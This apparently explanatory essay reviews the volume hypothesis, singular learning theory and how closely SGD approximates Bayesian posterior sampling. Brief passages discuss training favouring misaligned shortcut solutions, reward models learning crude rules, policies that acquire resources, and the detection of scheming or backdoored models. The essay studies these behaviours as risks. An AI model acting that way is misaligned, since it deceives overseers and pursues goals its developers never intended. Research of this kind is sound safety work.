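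At first the walk mostly visits the pairs of accuracies that the most networks share. Each visit raises the estimate for that pair, which makes another visit less likely. If a thousand times as many networks share one pair as another, the walk will visit both equally often only once the first pair's estimate is also a thousand times the second's. When the visit counts are nearly even, the algorithm resets them and replaces f with its square root, so later visits change the estimates by less. Pakman and colleagues stopped when the natural logarithm of f had fallen from 1 to 1/131,072.

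To make this feasible, they counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy inside a window about ten percentage points wide. They chose the window by trial and error so that it contained the most common accuracy. Four or six walks ran in parallel on overlapping parts of the window and sometimes swapped networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

Among networks with no training errors, the number with a given test accuracy falls steeply on either side of the most common accuracy. A network picked at random from this group would therefore almost certainly have close to the most common accuracy, so researchers can use that accuracy to estimate how well guess and check would do without running it.

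Two earlier projects used related methods on networks with continuous weights, estimating volumes instead of counting. The results of both favoured the volume hypothesis. Zhang's networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units and learned to separate two arms of a spiral from 40 points. In the smallest network, the average test accuracy across weight space was 83%, compared with 71% for networks that Adam had trained to the same loss, so a difference in loss can't explain the gap. Adam's accuracy may have been lower than it could have been, however, because Zhang used one step size and no small batches, and longer training raised the accuracy to 74%.

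Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to four machine-learning tasks. They used methods for simulating molecules, treating the weights as atomic positions. Entropy here is the logarithm of volume, so high-entropy networks come from the largest part of weight space at a given training loss. These networks matched or beat the ones SGD found. The advantage faded in a network 1,000 units wide, and in the journal version Yang and colleagues (2026) describe it as more pronounced in narrower networks.

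### How far more data close the gap

Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD while Yang and colleagues found none. They ran their counts with 30, 300 and 600 training images, using all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST. They tested the base network, a version with an extra convolutional layer, and a version with a hidden layer twice as wide.

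For comparison, they trained the same networks with a method that keeps continuous weights but uses only their signs to compute outputs. They call this gradient descent, although they used Adam. Each table cell gives the most common test accuracy among random fits, followed by the average test accuracy after full-batch training, both in percent.

| Dataset | Training images | Base network | Deeper network | Wider network |
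|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 | 29.5 / 55.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 68.7 / 84.1 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 | 72.9 / 85.5 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 | 32.4 / 53.6 | 33.4 / 61.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 62.0 / 77.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 | 65.6 / 71.0 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

For the base network on digits, the advantage of training falls from 30.2 percentage points with 30 images to 16.6 with 300 and 13.5 with 600. All the gaps narrow between 30 and 300 images, but the trend is less clear after that. With the deeper network on digits, the gap widens from 8.3 to 12.6 points, and three of the six gaps widen slightly when training uses small batches instead of the full batch. These reversals are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they may be noise.

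The gap on MNIST narrows partly because it is measured in percentage points, which leaves less room for a difference as both methods approach 100%. More data greatly improve random fits, but on digits they reduce trained networks' errors by a larger proportion. With 30 images of digits, a typical random fit of the base network makes 1.7 times as many errors on new images as a trained one, and with 600 images it makes 2.2 times as many. On clothing images, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

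The size of the training set also cannot fully explain the earlier disagreement. Yang and colleagues used only 250 images in their digit experiment and Zhang used 40 points, both within or close to the range where Pakman and colleagues found that training had a clear advantage. But Yang's digit network had just 362 parameters, between one and two per training image, while the base network in the table has about 250 weights per image when there are 300 images. Random fits may therefore do best when the network is barely large enough for its data, which would also explain why their advantage faded in Yang's widest network.

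Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. That is a reasonable reading of the results for up to 600 images, but no one knows whether the remaining gap would vanish with 60,000 images, or in a language model. Binary weights also differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks.

They also object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the examples used to test it, so the claim that good solutions fill most of weight space depends on more than the architecture and training data. They think it is more accurate to say that the architecture favours simple functions, which generalise well if the target is simple. In the invented example with red circles and blue squares, the colour rule fills three quarters of the weight space that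 fits the training data. Whether this supports the volume hypothesis depends on the right answer for a red square.

### The volume around one trained network

One can also start from a trained network and measure how much of weight space behaves like it. This has the advantage of working for networks far too large for guess and check. Scherlis and Belrose do so by choosing random directions and finding how far the weights can move in each before the network's predictions change noticeably. If r is that distance and n is the number of weights, then

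volume ∝ average of rⁿ over all directions

The power n makes this hard to estimate. In a network with 31 million weights, a direction that extends 1% further contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the average. A few rare directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose sample the flatter directions more often, using the averages of squared gradients that Adam already keeps, and then correct for this bias. They also weight each point by the prior, because some weights have no effect on the outputs and would make the unweighted volume infinite.

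Even the improved estimates are probably too low. The figure of one in 10^360,000,000 for the language model Pythia 31M comes from this method, and is equivalent to nearly twelve factors of ten per weight. Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close this figure is to the true value, so comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute numbers.

In one such comparison, Scherlis and Belrose trained one copy of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally and "poisoned" another by adding a term to the loss that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned copy still fitted the ordinary training data but generalised worse. It had the larger volume for much of training, but the order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit, and it ended training with the smaller volume.

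The final result is what the volume hypothesis predicts, but it is a fairly weak test. Ordinary training does not produce poisoned networks, possibly because their volume is small, but possibly because nothing in the ordinary loss pushes towards them. Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors or scheming, but they did not test this here.

Scherlis and Belrose also offer a conjecture about why adaptive optimizers such as Adam often generalise worse than SGD. These methods roughly approximate natural gradient descent, which takes steps of equal size in function space rather than weight space. If simple functions are easy to find because they occupy so much weight space, an optimizer that corrects for this unevenness will lose some of the benefit. Sharpness-aware minimization, which lowers the worst loss in a small region around the current weights, would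 do the opposite by favouring large flat basins. Scherlis and Belrose report no experiment on the conjecture, which would also need to explain why the adaptive optimizers in Mingard's digit experiment differed so much from one another.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, make a more demanding comparison by adding more correctly labelled images rather than wrongly labelled ones. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is one of the solutions that training on those 60 could have found. It labels about 98% of test images correctly, against 67.5% for a network trained on the 60 alone. Yet when Fan and colleagues measured each network's volume using only the loss on the 60 images, the network trained on all 60,000 had a much smaller volume.

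Training found the larger basin, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but the larger basin did not contain the better solution. Discussions of volume often treat finding larger basins and finding better solutions as the same thing. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. In their account, extra data help by shrinking the large, mediocre basins faster than the good ones, until a good one is the largest. On digits, the greatest distance the weights could move fell by about a third for every tenfold increase in data. For a fixed training set, however, larger basins tended to go with better accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization found larger basins than the Adam variant AdamW and generalised modestly better.

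If a solution occupies a large share of weight space, there is reason to expect that training will find it, but the solution may not be a good one.

Even the first claim has exceptions. On a small spiral task and on arithmetic modulo 97, training sometimes found a smaller basin than those found by training on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many of these small basins that their combined volume could exceed that of the few larger ones. That would reconcile the results with the volume hypothesis, which concerns total volume, but they did not count the basins. The differences in basin size were also about as large as the variation between runs.

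The arithmetic task shows grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and starts to generalise only much later. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose dramatically, and the volume around the network shrank steadily. This seems to conflict with *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), in which Zhang, Shang and colleagues estimated volumes over the whole of weight space and found that networks which generalise have an especially large advantage in volume under grokking. They argue that ordinary optimizers lower the loss too quickly and get stuck among solutions that don't generalise. Both findings can hold if each solution that generalises has a small volume but there are very many of them. In that case SGD starts out in a part of weight space with little posterior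 probability, and needs thousands of further passes to leave it.

### Guessing near pretrained weights

Random sampling becomes practical for large language models if the search starts from a pretrained model, one that has already learned from a large body of text. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) make up to thousands of copies of such a model, each with small random changes to all its weights. They score each copy on a task, keep the best 50 and combine their answers by vote. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, reinforcement-learning methods that improve a model step by step, with the same amount of training computation.

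In tests on models with up to 32 billion weights, random changes to the weights were more likely to help larger models. The chance of helping also depends on what the model learned first. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue simple curves, then looked for nearby weights that continued a straight line well. They found none near untrained weights but plenty near the weights of a network that had learned many kinds of curve.

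This gives the volume hypothesis only limited support. Good solutions fill a noticeable share of weight space near a large pretrained model, so the choice of optimizer may have little effect on the model's final score on a new task. But gradient descent found that neighbourhood, and keeping the 50 top-scoring samples is not the same as drawing from a posterior. Gan and Isola also caution that some of the gains come from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning.

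The altered models that improved most on one task often got worse at others, and this specialisation increased with model size. A developer who picked a model for its mathematics score could therefore get any of several models that differ in how well they write code or answer chemistry questions.

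## How a posterior trades accuracy against simplicity

Any estimate of a basin's volume depends on how much extra loss one tolerates. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which studies how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. He used that rate to work out which region of weight space holds most of the posterior for a given number of training examples. With few examples, most of the posterior can lie near a simple solution with slightly higher loss, but it moves to a more accurate and more complex solution as the number of examples grows. This is the most developed Bayesian account in alignment research, and some researchers have used it to argue why training might produce misaligned systems.

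### The local learning coefficient

Suppose a network's weights sit at a local minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. For small ε, the volume roughly follows a power law:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a local version of a number that Watanabe had defined for the whole weight space. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes about λ extra bits to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum. In this theory, a solution is simple if its λ is low, meaning that a large volume of nearby weights has almost the same loss.

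If the loss is w², the weights within the tolerance ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. In a bowl-shaped loss with d weights, λ is d/2, so complexity depends only on the number of weights. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, contrasts this with the loss a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Its low-loss region is a thin cross around the two axes. The area of the cross shrinks like √ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, so λ is 1/2 even though there are two weights. On a square running from −1 to 1 in each direction, with a tolerance of 0.0001, the cross covers about 5.6% of the area, while the low-loss region of the bowl a² + b² covers about 0.008%.

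Neural networks are more like the cross than the bowl. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, for instance, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. Statisticians call such models singular, and their λ can be far below d/2.

This kind of simplicity depends on the weights, the loss and the data distribution. It doesn't have to match what a person would call a simple rule. For example, a goal that takes five words to state could have a high λ in a particular architecture.

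### Free energy and the crossover

The posterior probability of a region U is proportional to

Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n L(w)) p(w) dw, taken over U

where n is the number of training examples, p(w) is the prior and L(w) is now the average loss per example. The best weights in the region, with loss L, contribute a factor of e^(−nL). Weights whose average loss is more than about 1/n higher contribute little, because their total loss is higher by more than 1. The volume of the weights that remain is about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

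F ≈ nL + λ log n

The logarithm is natural. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. Watanabe proved this formula, with smaller correction terms, for losses that satisfy certain smoothness conditions.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one's and a λ 50 higher. Relative to the simple solution, the better fit raises the complex solution's log posterior probability by 0.01n, and the higher λ lowers it by 50 log n.

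| Training examples | Gain from better fit | Cost of complexity | Approximate posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | 10^157 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 50,000 | 500 | 541 | 10^18 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | Even |
| 60,000 | 600 | 550 | 10^22 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 691 | 10^4,043 to 1 for the complex solution |

The accuracy gain grows in proportion to n and the complexity penalty only with the logarithm of n, so the posterior eventually favours the more accurate solution. The switch, which researchers call a Bayesian phase transition, is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference between the gain and the penalty. Between 50,000 and 60,000 examples, the odds change by about 40 orders of magnitude. The exact crossover point is less certain than the table suggests because the formula leaves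 out terms that grow very slowly or not at all, including the prior's density near each solution. If the omitted terms differed by 100 in favour of the simple solution, the crossover would move to about 65,000 examples.

When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ, and does so more strongly as n grows. In the example of the red circles and blue squares, more error-free examples left the odds between the colour rule and the shape rule unchanged, because each setting of the weights either fitted the data or did not. Here the loss is graded, and many of the weight settings around a solution fit the data only slightly worse than it does. Each new example penalises these settings further, and a solution with a higher λ loses more of its surrounding volume as a result.

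Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network compresses six inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. If each input's weights are drawn as an arrow in a plane, the arrow tips form a regular polygon in the solutions they studied. The pentagon leaves one input out and has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7. The hexagon includes all six and has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. Its λ is 1.5 higher because it constrains three more parameters, each of which adds a half. As Chen and colleagues increased the amount of data, the posterior they sampled made the main switch that the formula predicts.

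Watanabe also proved that the expected error of the posterior predictive on new data is about λ/n. This supports the idea that solutions with a low λ generalise well, although the result applies to the posterior's average over all networks, not to a single network.

### The argument that finite data favour misaligned solutions

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the crossover to alignment. Suppose developers write thousands of pages of specifications, and only fully aligned behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss. Following every rule and exception may require many precisely set weights. A shortcut that complies on most training inputs may require fewer. If the shortcut's loss is higher by ΔL and its λ is lower by Δλ, the posterior favours the shortcut as long as

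n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

So a specification that is perfect in the limit of infinite data could still lead to a misaligned system. This goes further than the usual worry that two solutions fit the training data equally well, because here one solution fits better, but there is too little data for the posterior to favor it.

The problem is worse when the shortcut differs from aligned behaviour only in rare situations. Suppose they differ on one input in a million, where the shortcut's loss is higher by 1. Then ΔL is 0.000001, and with a Δλ of 50 the posterior favours the shortcut until there are about a billion examples.

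The argument depends on aligned behaviour having the higher λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give plausible reasons for this, such as the many edge cases in human values, but it remains an assumption about the geometry of real networks. In their own main example from deep learning, the preference for simplicity was helpful. The small transformers studied by Carroll and colleagues first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then with more training settled on a more complex one that had memorised the training tasks. Levine also points out that we can't tell from the theory whether the solution with the lowest λ is the intended one or a shortcut.

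### The extension to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives rewards, and training adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. There are no correct labels, so a posterior needs something in place of the likelihood. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) use regret, which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward the policy earns. They define a generalised posterior proportional to

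p(w) × exp(−n G(w))

where G(w) is an estimate of the policy's regret from n episodes. Earlier versions of the agent may have produced those episodes. The estimate corrects for this by weighting each episode by the ratio of its probability under the policy being judged to its probability under the policy that produced it.

Elliott and colleagues prove that this posterior follows the same formula, with regret in place of loss: F ≈ nG + λ log n. The theorem assumes that no possible episode earns more than an optimal policy would earn on average from the same starting point. Environments without chance satisfy this if the network can represent an optimal policy. The assumption fails in a casino, where a lucky gambler can earn more than the best possible average. For policies that are only locally optimal, the proof also needs a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which has to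 be checked case by case. This condition matters for alignment because the simple, misaligned policies in the argument are only locally optimal.

Regret also has no natural unit, whereas the loss in supervised learning is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose two policies differ in regret by 0.01 dollars per episode and in λ by 50. The crossover comes at about 54,500 episodes. If the developer records the same rewards in cents, the difference in regret becomes 1 and the crossover comes at about 280 episodes, even though the task is the same. A forecast from this posterior therefore needs an independent reason for choosing a reward scale.

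Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The agents typically went through three stages. At first they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later they headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese if it was on the way. In the end they went straight to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the average estimate of λ was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Regret fell sharply at each transition while λ rose. Chen and colleagues had earlier seen this pattern when they trained their polygon network with SGD, and had called it "opposing staircases".

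A developer who stopped training at the second stage would have an agent that heads for the corner and often misses the cheese, which illustrates the alignment worry. Elliott and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could explain why reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, learn crude rules such as "longer responses are better". They also suggest that the posterior could favour a policy of always acquiring resources because it might be simpler than many policies tailored to different tasks. They did not test either suggestion.

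During the third stage, the estimate of λ gradually fell although the agents' behaviour hardly changed. The same policy can therefore have different values of λ, depending on how the weights implement it, which complicates reading λ as the complexity of a policy.

The staircases are also weaker evidence for the Bayesian account than they first appear. Levine describes an exactly solvable case, a deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. When the weights start small, gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the others one by one, so the loss falls in steps without any posterior. The plateaus in that case lie near saddle points, from which some directions still lead downhill, so the standard definition of λ, which requires a local minimum, does not apply. Levine lists it as an open problem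 to find the right definition and prove that λ, so defined, rises as the loss falls.

### From the posterior to training

The n in the formula counts training examples, but a training run is a sequence of optimizer steps. The theory does not determine what n should be when forecasting the result of a run. Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples and trains on them for 100 passes. The posterior still uses an n of 10,000, and in the example above it favours the simple solution by 10^157 to 1 however long training continues. If the developer instead counts every example processed, n is a million and the formula overwhelmingly favours the complex solution.

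Elliott and colleagues count the episodes the agent has seen so far, which is more natural in reinforcement learning because each batch contains new episodes. But they describe this as an attempt to match two different processes, and say that how their posterior relates to the networks SGD produces is an open question. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make their alignment argument conditional on the hypothesis that the solutions SGD favors change over training as those the posterior favors change with more data. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and cite the comparisons by Mingard and colleagues as partial support.

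*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives a partial theory for an idealised optimizer, which runs gradient descent on a fixed dataset with a very small step size and random noise of equal strength in every direction. Once the loss is zero, the weights can still drift among the solutions that fit perfectly. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero on both axes, but λ is 1/2 on the x-axis and 1/4 on the y-axis. Larsson's analysis suggests that weights starting on the x-axis drift until they reach the y-axis and then stay on it permanently. In general, the drift leads towards solutions with a lower λ.

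This mechanism needs no growing dataset, so it avoids confusing training examples with training steps. But it describes only movement among solutions that fit equally well, whereas the alignment argument is about a simple solution with a higher loss. Larsson identifies the likely limiting behaviour but does not prove that the process converges to it. The analysis excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner, and it requires noise that is equal in all directions, which ordinary SGD does not have.

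### Using the posterior as a measuring instrument

Many researchers who use singular learning theory have a reply to these objections. They let SGD find a network by whatever means and use a posterior only to examine the neighbourhood of the result. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call this neighbourhood's posterior a local Bayesian model. If w* is the trained network, its density is proportional to

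exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) × |w − w*|²)

The second term is a bell-shaped prior centred on the trained network. A larger γ keeps the samples closer to it. The number β is the inverse of the temperature, and values below 1 flatten the posterior. To draw samples, researchers start at w* and run gradient descent with added random noise. Lau and colleagues then estimate λ from how much the loss rises on average:

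λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*), with β = 1 / log n

With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,620, so an average rise of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 92. Lau and colleagues found the method accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the true values are known.

They also used it on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower λ and better test accuracy, even where the training loss was close to zero. As with the optimizers in the digit experiment, the full posterior cannot explain these differences, but the local estimates reflect the optimizer's effect.

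Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply the method to grokking in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, and explicitly avoid equating sample size with training time. In their account, λ ranks the solutions that fit the training data, while the optimizer determines when the network moves between them. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and estimated λ from the training data alone. After the networks had fitted those data, λ rose to a peak and declined while accuracy on new sums climbed.

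The evidence for that decline comes from the paper's measurements, not its formulas. For p possible numbers and K hidden units, Cullen and colleagues derive a λ of at most pK/2 for a network that memorises with its hidden layer frozen, and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical network that has learned useful features. The second value is larger, which seems to contradict the decline. But the two are not directly comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden weights as fixed, and Cullen and colleagues present the second only as a reference value that real networks may fall below.

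These measurements can also be reconciled with the finding by Fan and colleagues that the volume around a network shrinks during grokking. λ measures how fast volume disappears as the tolerance tightens, and a small basin can lose volume slowly. If one basin has volume ε at tolerance ε and another has volume 0.01 × √ε, the first is ten times as large as the second at a tolerance of 0.01 but a tenth as large at 0.000001. Consistent with this, Cullen and colleagues found that λ kept falling after their networks had generalised, while the average curvature of the loss increased.

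Susceptibilities, another local measurement, estimate how an average over the local posterior would respond to a small change in the training data. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate 16 by 16 grids in which filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. Some squares must be filled or the path will break. The susceptibility for those squares suggested that the model would learn about paths more easily from sparsely filled grids. The model did learn faster when they retrained it with more of these grids, and more slowly with more of the densely filled ones. The sizes of the loss and its gradient predicted this less clearly.

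Such a measurement assumes that the network is close enough to a local minimum for λ to be meaningful, and that the noisy sampler explores the neighbourhood properly. It does not assume that SGD samples from the posterior, or that n is related to training time. Its results may depend on the step size, on γ and on nβ. Hitchcock and colleagues had to tune all three together and did not systematically test how much these choices affect the results. To learn about a network's internal workings this way, one must also assume that the shape of the loss around the weights reflects the computation they perform, which Wang and Murfet treat as a separate hypothesis.

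Even a perfect local measurement of λ does not give the probability that training will produce this network rather than another. If a developer learned that a scheming model has a λ of 300 and an honest one a λ of 350, they would still need a rule connecting λ to what SGD finds to predict which model training is more likely to produce.

Wang and Murfet try to close that gap by using local measurements to change which algorithm training finds. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, but left out incorrectly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "())(". A model can therefore fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Wang and Murfet measured which training examples would raise λ for one rule more than for the other, and trained 100 new models on each of three datasets.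 Models trained on the original data classified an average of 31% of the omitted kind of sequence correctly, and most had learned to count. When Wang and Murfet added almost-nested sequences, which raised λ for the nesting rule, all 100 models learned to count. Adding sequences with almost equal counts raised the average accuracy to 50%.

The last result went in the intended direction, though for a different reason than Wang and Murfet expected. They thought the added sequences would raise λ for the counting rule, but λ fell for both rules, and fell more for nesting. The experiment is good evidence that differences in λ can help predict how a change in the data will affect training. It is weaker evidence that SGD chooses between solutions according to their posterior probabilities, since the original data produced models of both kinds. With 10,000 examples and equal losses, a difference of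 5 in λ would give posterior odds of about 10^20 to one, so practically every model would learn the same rule if SGD followed the posterior. So either the two rules have almost the same λ and the outcome depends on terms missing from the formula, or SGD does not choose between them according to the posterior.

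## Gradient noise as a sampler

Agreement between SGD and the posterior would be less surprising if something made SGD act as a sampler, and the usual candidate is gradient noise. Because each batch gives a slightly different gradient, the weights keep moving even at a minimum of the average loss. They can settle into a stationary distribution, in which they still move but the probability of finding them in any given region stays constant. If SGD's stationary distribution were the posterior, a network taken from a long enough run would be a posterior sample, as in the weight reading.

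### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is a noisy form of gradient descent whose stationary distribution is the posterior. Let U(w) be the total training loss minus the logarithm of the prior, so that the posterior is proportional to exp(−U(w)). Each step of size η moves the weights from w to

w − η∇U(w) + √(2η) × z

where ∇U is the gradient of U and z is fresh random noise with a variance of 1 in every direction.

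A single weight w shows why this works. If U is hw²/2, with curvature h, the posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/h. At each step of size η, the pull towards the minimum lowers the weight's variance V by about 2ηhV, and the noise raises it by 2η. The two effects balance when V is 1/h, the posterior variance. The step size cancels out, so smaller steps slow the process without changing the variance it settles at, though the match is exact only in the limit of very small steps.

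In 2011, Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced a practical version called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which computes the gradient on small batches and adds the noise z.

### SGD close to a minimum

The only noise in ordinary SGD comes from its batches. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), Mandt, Hoffman and Blei worked out how this noise affects SGD near a minimum when the step size is constant. They assume that the noise follows a bell curve and is equally strong everywhere near the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is bowl-shaped.

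Suppose the average loss per example has curvature a in some direction, where the prior's contribution counts as part of the loss. Let c be the variance of the gradient from a single example and B the batch size. Each step then lowers the weight's variance by about 2ηaV and raises it by η²c/B, so V settles at ηc/(2aB). For many weights at once, the balance becomes

AΣ + ΣA = (η/B) × C

Here A is the matrix of curvatures, C describes the gradient noise, and Σ is the covariance of the weights, which measures how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together.

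With n training examples, the posterior variance in a direction of curvature a is 1/(na). SGD's variance depends on the step size, so one can tune it towards this value. Mandt and colleagues show that the best single step size is

η* = 2B / (n × c̄)

where c̄ is the average noise variance per weight. They also show that SGD would sample the posterior exactly if it scaled its steps by the inverse of the noise matrix C. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes the size of Σ but not its shape. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the covariance they predicted closely matched the one they observed.

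Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, combined these settings into a noise scale, g ≈ ηn/B. Doubling both the step size and the batch size leaves it unchanged. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 images of digits and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the step size over two orders of magnitude, as the noise scale predicts. They proposed that noise drives SGD towards minima that are broad as well as deep, which have more posterior probability around them.

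The experiment is good evidence that the amount of noise matters. But any theory in which noise helps up to a point would predict the same peak, so the result is weak evidence that SGD samples the posterior. Smith and Le also acknowledge that batch noise is uneven. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) states that η/B can be read as a temperature only in special cases, such as when the noise is about equal in all directions.

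### Uneven noise

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 100 in another. The table gives the variance of the weights in each direction as a multiple of 1/n, with the best single step size for each kind of noise.

| Distribution | Flat direction (curvature 1) | Sharp direction (curvature 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 1 | 0.01 |
| SGD, equal noise in both directions | 1 | 0.01 |
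| SGD, noise variance proportional to curvature | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If gradients are equally noisy in both directions, SGD reproduces the posterior's 100 to 1 ratio of variances between the flat and sharp directions. If the noise grows in proportion to curvature, the extra noise in the sharp direction offsets the stronger pull there, and the variances become equal. SGD's variance is then about one-fiftieth of the posterior's in the flat direction and twice the posterior's in the sharp one.

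This could produce false alarms. Suppose a network behaves dangerously on some unfamiliar input if its weights move at least two posterior standard deviations one way along the flat direction. The probability of such a move is 2.3% under the posterior, but about one in 10^45 under the SGD distribution in the last row. In the sharp direction, the posterior instead underestimates the chance of a large move. A move of at least four posterior standard deviations is about 70 times as likely under SGD as under the posterior.

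The average loss is the same in all three rows, so it would not reveal the mismatch. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) makes the general point that even and uneven noise of equal total strength produce the same average loss, so one has to measure each direction separately.

Measurements on real networks are closer to the last row than to the posterior. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) started 50 SGD runs from one trained language model with 6.6 million weights and tracked its 20 sharpest directions. The variance levelled off at about the same value in all 20 directions, regardless of their curvature.

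The evidence for flatter directions is less consistent. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, trained a small network on MNIST and found that the weights varied less in flatter directions, the reverse of the posterior's pattern. The variance grew roughly as the square of the curvature. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that Feng and Tu introduced significant artefacts by choosing their directions from the path of the weights. They used the directions of curvature instead and found a weaker reversal, in which the variance was proportional to the curvature up to a certain curvature and constant above it.

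Kühn and Rosenow attribute the reversal to using every training example exactly once per pass, which makes the noise from the different batches add up to roughly zero over a full pass. In a sharp direction, the pull towards the minimum erases each random push long before later batches can cancel it. In a flat direction, the pushes last long enough to be cancelled. Ignashin and colleagues drew each batch independently, which removes this effect, and found in a smaller model that the weights kept spreading along nearly flat directions for as long as the experiment ran. The two results are consistent, and the weights do not settle into the posterior's wide spread along flat directions in either case.

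The noise also varies with the weights. With squared-error loss, it disappears once the network fits every example perfectly, and the weights stop at the first perfect fit they reach. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, can get stuck along flat directions, and that uneven noise can keep the weights circulating around a minimum. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) adds that large jumps often seem to be more common than under a normal distribution.

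### Step sizes and adaptive updates

Large steps distort the distribution even when the noise is equal in all directions. According to a formula in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026), Langevin dynamics with a finite step size has a variance of

(1/h) × 2/(2 − ηh)

instead of 1/h. Take curvatures of 1 and 100 for U. At a step size of 0.01, the variance in the sharp direction is twice the posterior's, so the ratio between the directions falls from 100 to about 50. At 0.0199, just below the point where the process becomes unstable, the weights vary more in the sharp direction than in the flat one.

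In SGD, the curvature also differs from batch to batch. Ignashin and colleagues show that continuous-time theory can then predict a stationary distribution where none exists. For example, with an average curvature of 1, a step size of 1 and a between-batch curvature variance of 1.5, the theory predicts a finite variance for the parameters, but under SGD that variance grows exponentially.

Another problem is that developers usually shrink the step size towards the end of training. Langevin dynamics keeps the same distribution when the steps get smaller, but under SGD the variance of every weight shrinks in proportion to the step size, if the weights have time to adjust. If the step size falls to zero slowly enough, SGD ends at the minimum, which is the peak of the local posterior rather than a sample from it.

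A faster decay can leave different directions at different temperatures. Suppose the remaining step sizes add up to 0.05. Ignoring new noise, the weights keep 95% of their distance from the minimum in a direction of curvature 1, but only 0.7% in a direction of curvature 100. The flat direction therefore keeps most of its spread from earlier in training, while the sharp one loses almost all of it.

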